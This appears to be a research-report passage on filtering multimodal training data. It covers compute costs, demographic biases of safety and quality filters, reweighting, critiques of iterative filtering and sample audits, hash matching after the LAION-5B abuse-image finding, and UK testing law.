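Large judges turn every kind of input into tokens, so token counts can be used to roughly compare how much computation each kind needs. For its Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* page lists 1,120 tokens for an image by default, 25 for a second of sound and 70 for a frame of video. Google considers 70 tokens per frame enough for recognising and describing most actions. The default is one frame per second, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

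| Item | Tokens | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 1,120 | Default setting; the low setting uses 280 |
| One hour of speech as a transcript | 12,000 | 150 words a minute, four tokens for every three words |
| One hour of sound | 90,000 | 25 tokens a second |
| One hour of video without sound | 252,000 | One frame a second, 70 tokens each |
| One hour of video with sound | 342,000 | The two previous rows added |

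Judging audio directly takes about 7.5 times as many tokens as judging its transcript, not counting the computation used for transcription. Judging source code takes the same amount of computation as judging other text, unless the developer also runs the code.

A million hours of video sampled once a second gives 3.6 billion frames. That is 252 billion tokens at 70 tokens per frame, or about 4 trillion if the judge processes every frame as a full image. At its reported speed of 0.075 seconds per image, the smallest LlavaGuard model would take 8.6 years to process the frames on one graphics processor, or about a month on a hundred. CLUE would take about 2,500 years on one processor at its fastest speed of 22 seconds per image.

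These token counts are design choices. Another page, Google's *Understand and count tokens*, gives 32 tokens for a second of sound and 263 for a second of video. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, uses about 50 sound tokens and 288 picture tokens per window, according to *OmniPack* (2026). *OmniFocus* (2026) gives the window as two seconds, so the model uses about 25 sound tokens and 144 picture tokens a second. *OmniVinci* (2025) also gives 25 tokens a second for sound and warns that an hour of it could overwhelm a model's context. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes compressing sound from 25 representations a second to one, which would cut an hour from 90,000 to 3,600. A judge built this way would need much less computation, but a developer should check that it can still detect a brief scream or a change of tone.

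Filtering also has to be cheap compared with training. By a common approximation, a model performs 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads and 6 for each token it trains on. If a judge reads the training data once and the new model trains on it once, with the same number of tokens, then

filtering cost / training cost = judge's parameters / (3 × model's parameters)

Filtering with a judge of half a billion parameters adds 2.4% to the computation needed to train a model of 7 billion, while a judge as large as the model adds 33%. O'Brien and colleagues' staged text filter added less than 1%. Filtering video can add much more because developers discard so much of it. In a pipeline like the one for Cosmos, which kept about 4% of its clips, a judge that ran before the quality filters would process 25 times as much data as the model trained on, so the small judge would add about 60%.

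### Which images disappear

The harmless images that a filter removes resemble harmful ones, so they aren't a random sample. Similarly, the text filters wrongly flagged source code, and the child filter wrongly flagged other people. To check the effect on DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained two versions of its earlier generator GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less violent and sexual content. But when prompted with "a ceo", it generated almost only men, whereas the unfiltered version generated more men than women.

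The filters used only the pictures, so OpenAI could use the captions as an independent check, counting certain words before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. That difference seems too small to explain the near-disappearance of female executives, so the generator may have amplified it, or the losses may have been larger among some kinds of picture.

OpenAI suggests that the web shows women in more sexual contexts and that its own classifiers may also have been biased. Caption counts can't separate these causes. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites 2023 reporting that detectors of sexual images tend to flag women more often than men, which makes classifier bias plausible.

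Quality filters may change who appears in a dataset even more than safety filters do, because they remove much more of the data. Aubin and colleagues' safety filters removed 2.1% of MONET's source images. The CLIP filter in DataComp, a benchmark for building image-text datasets, removes the 70% of pairs with the lowest CLIPScores. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from the web.

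Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" had some of the lowest pass rates among captions that named an identity. The filter kept 48% of English pairs but no more than about 35% for any other common language, and it favoured websites from Western countries. In about 11,000 pictures with a single face, software classified 42% more faces as male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. The filter kept 20% to 24% of the pictures of women between 40 and 69, compared with 28% for men of the same ages. Among people under 20, it kept a larger share of the girls and young women than of the boys and young men.

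Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already rare often lost the largest share. They used error-prone software to guess gender and age, and they don't claim that changing only a person's gender would change the filter's decision. The filter may remove more of some groups because they appear more often on websites with poor captions, but whatever the reason, the filtered dataset contains fewer of them.

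Other filters shift the balance the other way. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited a program that rates how attractive pictures are. Developers used the program to select training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Pictures were more likely to be in its top-rated set if their captions mentioned women, and less likely if they mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. The program gave its top rating to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès and to none of 479 by Salvador Dalí.

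A developer who uses both a sexual-content filter and this program might end up with the original proportion of women, but with more pictures chosen for looking attractive and fewer of other kinds. Counting captions that contain "woman" wouldn't reveal the change.

Filtering also affects what trained models can recognise. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 5 billion CLIP-filtered pairs with models trained on 5 billion randomly sampled English pairs. The models trained on filtered data did better on standard Western tests but worse on tests of culturally diverse images. In *No Filter* (2024), restricting data to English had a similar effect. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.3% to 67.0%, but accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world, fell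 from 48.3% to 46.1%, a loss that a developer testing only on ImageNet would miss.

### Text filters, and what they imply for speech and video

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested seven text filters on web pages that mention real people. They looked up each person's gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that the five harm filters and one quality filter removed.

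| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (quality) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

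Every harm filter removed the most from one of the two groups of women, but the effect on the whole corpus was small. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, which removed the most (the second figure is calculated from these data). The imbalance already present in the web data was far larger than what the filters added. Some of the loss was intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed.

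The quality filter removed more mentions of men than of women, which would raise women's share to 24.7%. But it is no substitute for a harm filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

An average over all women can hide heavier losses in smaller groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These are shares of flagged sentences, so they don't show how much text about either group a whole corpus would lose.

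Two annotators in the same study would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they judged. This suggests that filters can flag acceptable sentences, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often they do, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and the annotators kept some that other people would remove, such as an advertisement for call girls.

No published audit appears to show which speakers a safety filter removes from a speech or video corpus. Results for text suggest that transcript filters will treat dialects differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image prompts. One wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English,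 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its false-positive rate fell for Jamaican English, and another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect, so filters can err in either direction on dialect.

In video, a small difference in error rate per frame can become a large one per clip. In the earlier example, the filter removed a 60-frame clip if it flagged any frame, so an error rate of 0.1% per frame led it to remove 5.8% of harmless clips. If the rate were 0.2% for frames showing women, the filter would remove 11.3% of harmless clips of women.

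### What reweighting can repair

OpenAI corrected DALL-E 2's imbalance by giving some of the images left after filtering more weight in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting the loss on every dog picture twice restores the balance.

OpenAI didn't have to name the affected groups in its real data. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, then gave image *x* the weight

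w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 4 (0.8 / 0.2).

The classifier must be fairly crude. If it could reproduce the filter's decisions exactly, it would find nothing to distinguish one kept image from another, so all of them would get the same weight and the balance wouldn't change. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that picks up broad categories. For a group *g*, the ideal weight is

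w(g) = K / k(g)

where *K* is the share of all images that the filter kept and *k(g)* is the share it kept of that group. In the example, *K* is 37.5%, so each dog gets a weight of 1.5 and each cat 0.75, which is again two to one.

With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, one up and one down. (OpenAI's text lists the words in inconsistent order, so it's unclear which went up.) When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, the model's pictures also became much more like the unfiltered model's on the examples that had shown bias. OpenAI aimed only to match the unfiltered model, which already drew more male than female executives, so reweighting leaves that bias in place.

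The method fails as *k(g)* approaches zero, because the weight grows without limit, and if no images remain, there is nothing to weight. In the top-rated set that Taylor and colleagues examined, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 26 used a form of "Latino" and none used "non-binary".

Repeating the images that remain after filtering doesn't fully replace the ones removed. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model on 100 billion different image-text pairs and another ten times on a random tenth of them, using the same amount of computation. On a test of guessing where household photographs came from, the first scored 41.7% and the second 35.9%. The two datasets had nearly the same mix of images, so the difference came from the lost variety. Giving some images heavy weights might also encourage a model to memorise them, since OpenAI found that the images its models reproduced all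 had near-duplicates in the training data.

Larger corpora leave more room for this kind of repair, because even 0.001% of 100 billion pairs is a million examples. That was Maori's share of the training data before the same Google DeepMind team raised seven rare languages to 1% each, about a thousandfold increase for Maori. Results for the rare languages improved considerably, while those for common languages fell slightly.

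When a filter removes harmless pictures by mistake, restoring them is better than giving extra weight to the ones that remain. A second judge can recover many of them, and OpenAI expected better filters to let it reclaim part of the 5% it had discarded. Reweighting is more useful for correcting the imbalance left after removing images that do break the rules. It can make up for a shortage of women in the remaining data if enough ordinary pictures of women are still there.

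## Do repeated filtering and human audit carry over from text?

Reweighting can repair some of the damage from a filter's mistakes, but it does nothing about the harmful items the filter missed. Young proposes catching those by filtering again with a model trained on the cleaner data, then having people check a sample of what remains. The proposal is recent (it cites work from January 2026) and includes no experiment.

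### Filter, retrain, repeat

The procedure starts with a corpus C₀, a constitution and a threshold *t*. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a model Mₙ on the current corpus Cₙ.
2. Have Mₙ score every document in Cₙ against the constitution, and keep those that score below *t*.

The kept documents form the next corpus:

Cₙ₊₁ = {d in Cₙ : score(Mₙ, d) < t}

Young expects the first model, trained on raw web data, to catch obvious cases such as slurs and direct instructions for violence. The next model has learned from less of this material, so it may recognise subtler harm. Meta reportedly did something similar when it used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, but Young found no study of deliberately repeated filtering.

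The loop ends at what Young calls a self-consistent corpus, C*. A model trained on this corpus finds nothing in it to remove:

score(Train(C*), d) < t for every d in C*

Repeated filtering must eventually stop removing documents. Each round either removes at least one document or leaves the corpus unchanged, so the number of rounds that remove anything can't exceed the number of documents in the original corpus.

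This result is correct but guarantees little. A judge that rejects everything produces an empty corpus in one round, and an empty corpus is self-consistent because it contains no document that a model could reject. If the judge accepts everything, the raw corpus is already self-consistent. Young acknowledges that the result doesn't guarantee agreement with human values. The limit on the number of rounds doesn't help in practice either, because it allows a billion pretraining runs for a billion documents.

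The loop also never rescores a document it has removed. If the first and crudest model removes a medical textbook, the textbook stays out even if a later model would have kept it. And because training is partly random, a round with no removals may only reflect the particular model used, and another model trained on the same corpus might remove some documents.

### Does each pass catch something new?

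Young calculates that if every round removes a share *p* of the remaining harmful content, the share left after *n* rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula holds only if each judge catches the same share of what the previous judges missed.

Suppose instead that the judges can never recognise 20% of the harmful content, perhaps because it is in a dialect they misread, and that they catch 80% of the rest in each round. After *n* rounds, the share left is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ. The first round removes 64% of the harmful content, so the table compares this case with a constant *p* of 64%.

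| Rounds | Harmful content left, constant *p* | Harmful content left, with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 23% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 20.0% |

After one round, a developer couldn't tell which case applied. If the judge doesn't change between rounds, the second pass removes nothing, because everything left has already scored below the threshold.

Retrained judges would change somewhat, but probably not enough for constant decay, because they would share most of their training documents, the constitution and the fine-tuning that made them judges. They might also get worse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did little better than chance on some questions about dangerous biology, so they would probably be poor at grading papers on it.

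Young answers that a model trained on clean text should notice overtly harmful content because it looks unlike the training data. But harmless text in a rare language also looks unusual, so this could add false alarms. Young concedes that the argument is weaker for subtle dual-use content. A more detailed constitution might help there, since O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. A developer could also use an unreleased, unfiltered model as a judge, but that means abandoning the idea that cleaner models make better judges.

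Young also expects later rounds to catch less, but argues that they would still be worthwhile. If the first round catches 80% of the harmful content and the second catches half of the rest, together they remove 90%. The arithmetic is right, but the second round requires a whole pretraining run. The developer could use far less computation by running a second judge of a different design over the same corpus, much as Aubin and colleagues combined three detectors for MONET. Detectors with different designs are more likely to make independent errors than successive versions of one model are.

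False alarms accumulate as well. Take a billion items, of which a million are harmful, and suppose that each round catches 90% of the remaining harmful items and wrongly removes 1% of the remaining harmless ones:

| Round | Harmful items removed | Harmless items removed | Harmless items lost per harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 9.99 million | 11 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 9.89 million | 110 |
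| 3 | 9,000 | 9.79 million | 1,088 |

Young suggests a gentler version that reweights documents instead of deleting them. The model compares documents in pairs, and each document's chance of appearing in the training data is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. Over a few rounds, this would keep dual-use documents at a lower weight. But if one document wins 60% of its comparisons every round and another wins 50%, the first becomes 1.2 times more likely to appear relative to the second each round. After ten rounds it is about 6 times as likely to appear, and after fifty about 9,000 times, so with enough rounds reweighting comes close to deletion.

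### The bound on lost capability

Young also offers a limit on how much useful material filtering can cost. Let *H* be the harmful documents, *U* the useful ones and *B* those that are both. If *S* is the share of harmful documents removed and *K* the share of useful documents kept, the claim is that

K ≥ 1 − S × |B| / |U|

A small example contradicts this. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 documents in both groups. If a filter removes exactly those 50, *S* is 0.5 and *K* is 950 / 1,000 = 0.95, but the formula gives a minimum *K* of 1 − 0.5 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.975.

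The proof goes wrong by assuming that useful documents are as common among the removed harmful documents as among all the harmful ones. On that assumption, removing 50 harmful documents would cost only 25 useful ones. This is an average case, although the proof presents it as the worst. In the real worst case, the filter removes the dual-use documents first:

K ≥ 1 − min(S × |H|, |B|) / |U|

This gives the correct 0.95, but it too holds only if the filter never removes a harmless document by mistake. On a large corpus, such mistakes can easily be the main loss. The filter in the previous section's example removed about 50 million of a billion images, nearly all of them harmless. Only a million images were harmful, so even if all of those had been useful, Young's formula would give a loss below 0.1%, when the loss was in fact about 5%. Filtering still removes less useful material when harmful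 and useful material overlap less.

### When the trained model can't be the judge

In Young's loop, the model that is trained on the corpus also judges it. An image generator that only turns prompts into pictures can't do this, because it can't read a rule and output a score. Its prediction error might show that a picture is unfamiliar, but not that the picture humiliates someone. A speech synthesiser has the same limitation. Code models, and models that answer in text about images or sound, could in principle both learn from the corpus and judge it.

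To filter training data for a generator, the developer needs a separate judge, such as a vision-language model. Retraining the generator doesn't change that judge, so a second filtering pass is useful only if something about the judge has changed.

One option is to retrain the judge on the filtered images. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) examined how the data used to train a filter affects what it selects. In its terms, a filter is trained on a "filter dataset" and selects an "induced dataset", which is then used to train an "induced model". In Young's loop, each induced model becomes the next filter.

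The paper rates a filter by how well a model trained on its selected data performs. It found that a filter that did well on ImageNet could select worse training data than a less accurate filter trained on a small amount of high-quality data. Cleaner data can therefore make a better filter, as Young hopes.

That result may not carry over to harm, because these filters selected pictures that match their captions. CLIP gets many mismatched examples during training because it also compares each picture with the captions of other pictures. A harm filter has no similar source of harmful examples, and a successful first pass removes many of those that a retrained filter could have learned from.

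A more promising option is to use the generator to find what the judge misses. The developer could prompt the generator for unsafe pictures, see which kinds still appear, search the corpus for similar images and add those the judge missed to the judge's training examples. The search may find nothing to remove, since a generator can also combine harmless parts into a harmful picture.

Repeated curation has worked when each round included a check small enough for people to do. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) describes a corpus of 17,938 Swedish parliamentary records from 1867 to 2024, with over 500 million words. The project evaluates each proposed change with automated tests and a random sample of 50 edits, and tracks remaining errors, such as speeches not yet matched to a speaker. The edits correct records instead of deleting them, and a missing speaker is much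 easier to define than harm. The sample is also small, so even if all 50 sampled edits were correct, up to about 6% of the edits in that change could still be wrong.

### What a random sample can show

Young argues that a corpus is easier to verify than a model, because people can read documents but not a model's internal representations. After the last round of filtering, reviewers would check a random sample and use standard statistics to extend their findings to the whole corpus.

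If a share *q* of the corpus is harmful, the chance that *n* random items include no harmful ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

q ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers find no harmful items in a sample of 10,000, about 0.03% of the corpus could still be harmful, or 300,000 items in a billion. To lower that limit to 10,000 items, they would have to check about 300,000 and find none harmful. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful item. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for the sample of 10,000 rises to 375,000 harmful items.

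This is good enough for some purposes. Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number, and 0.03% is far below the 1.2% in their original corpus. An audit of their filtered corpus would also have been informative, because at least two other classifiers flagged 1.0% of it, so a random sample of 10,000 images would have included about 100 flagged ones. But a clean sample gives almost no protection against planted code, where a handful of files can be enough to cause harm, or against images of child abuse, where even one is unacceptable.

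The work involved varies a great deal between modalities. The times per item in this table are assumptions:

| Item | Time per item | Hours for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a caption | 5 seconds | 14 |
| Short recording | 30 seconds | 83 |
| Web page | 2 minutes | 333 |
| Source code file | 10 minutes | 1,667 |
| Ten-minute video | 10 minutes | 1,667 |

Photographs take less time to review than text, so an image corpus may be easier to audit for harms that are visible at a glance. A video audit of this size would take one person about a year of full-time work. Reviewers could watch short clips instead, but they would miss harms that appear only over a longer sequence.

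Some of this work is distressing, because reviewers need to check removed items for false alarms as well as a random sample of kept items. In the billion-image example, 10,000 removed images would include about 185 harmful ones, whereas 10,000 kept images would include fewer than one on average. The paced sessions that Xu and colleagues used for labelling would be a sensible precaution here.

Even a perfect audit describes only the corpus. Friedrich and colleagues' generator still produced unsafe pictures after training on images that had all passed LlavaGuard. Young recognises a similar problem for text, where a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial could each pass review but together help someone make a weapon. Repeated filtering may worsen this problem, because each round removes the harms that are easiest to recognise and leaves those that can't be seen in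 any single document. Reading a corpus may well be easier than interpreting a model's internals, but a developer still has to test the model.

### Matching images that reviewers can't inspect

Human review is hardest to use for child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts who may hold it. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that one UK law covers taking, distributing and showing such material, and another covers possessing it. A developer therefore can't collect examples and send them to reviewers, as they could with pictures of weapons.

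The usual alternative is hash matching. A program computes a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The developer needs only the hashes, not the images. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, online services can remove matching files without anyone viewing them.

The method's main weakness is that it finds only known material. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a similar scan that the UK border force uses on phones. The scan takes about 15 seconds to check a device against a police database of millions of files, and it alerts the officer without showing the content. It can't detect images not yet in the database, such as newly made ones.

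Hash matching also has little in common with a constitution. It only checks whether a file matches an entry on a list, and the public can't inspect the images behind that list or debate its entries. Repeating the scan can help, but only because investigators keep adding images to the list.

### LAION-5B

The best-known use of hash matching on training data concerned LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. According to Gizmodo, the dataset contains links to images and information about each one, but not the images themselves.

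In September 2023, a researcher who had noticed suspicious keywords in image descriptions alerted David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel then searched for illegal images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that finds pictures similar to a known one. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team evaluated only a subset of the files, so the true number was probably higher.

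An ordinary audit of LAION-5B would almost certainly have missed all 3,226 items. If we count the dataset as five billion links, they are about one in 1.5 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would have had to look at about 4.6 million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Before this finding, researchers had believed that image generators made abuse images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless pictures of children, according to another Fortune (2023) article. The finding suggested that direct training on abuse images could also be a source, but didn't show how much those images contributed.

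Anyone who had downloaded the images also had a legal problem. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* quotes the team's conclusion that holding a downloaded copy, even in late 2023, "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images".

LAION took down LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M. It later put LAION-5B back online with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The new release, Re-LAION, doesn't change copies people had already downloaded or models already trained on them. Developers can use it to clean an older copy, as Aubin and colleagues did for MONET. But they can't check the cleaning by looking for abuse images themselves, so they have to trust the hash lists and the people who applied them.

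### Authorised testing in the UK

The UK has begun changing the law to allow some testing. In November 2025, the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* acknowledged that the law either prevented companies from testing whether an AI model could produce child abuse images or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. The government planned to let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child-safety charities, examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

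Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows ministers to create a legal defence for such testers. The defence covers offences that include making and possessing indecent images of children. Before the defence applies to anyone, ministers have to make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise individual testers, possibly with conditions.

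Such a defence could allow a more direct version of Creţu and colleagues' experiment, in which authorised testers check for abuse imagery itself instead of a harmless proxy. It is less clear whether the defence could cover inspecting a training corpus. The Act defines the permitted activity as testing whether technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. The definition includes activities "in connection with" such tests, so regulations might extend to the data behind a model under test. But it doesn't mention datasets, and a developer who wants to audit a corpus before training any model can't assume the defence would apply.

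Regulation may make tools that go beyond hash matching more common. In November 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom finalised rules that would require large platforms to detect abuse material even if nobody has fingerprinted it. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the rules apply only to content that users share publicly and would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. The rules don't cover training data, but a developer could use similar tools to look for abuse images that are missing from the hash lists. Measuring the tools' error rate would be difficult because someone with legal authority would have to examine the images they flag and a sample of those they don't.
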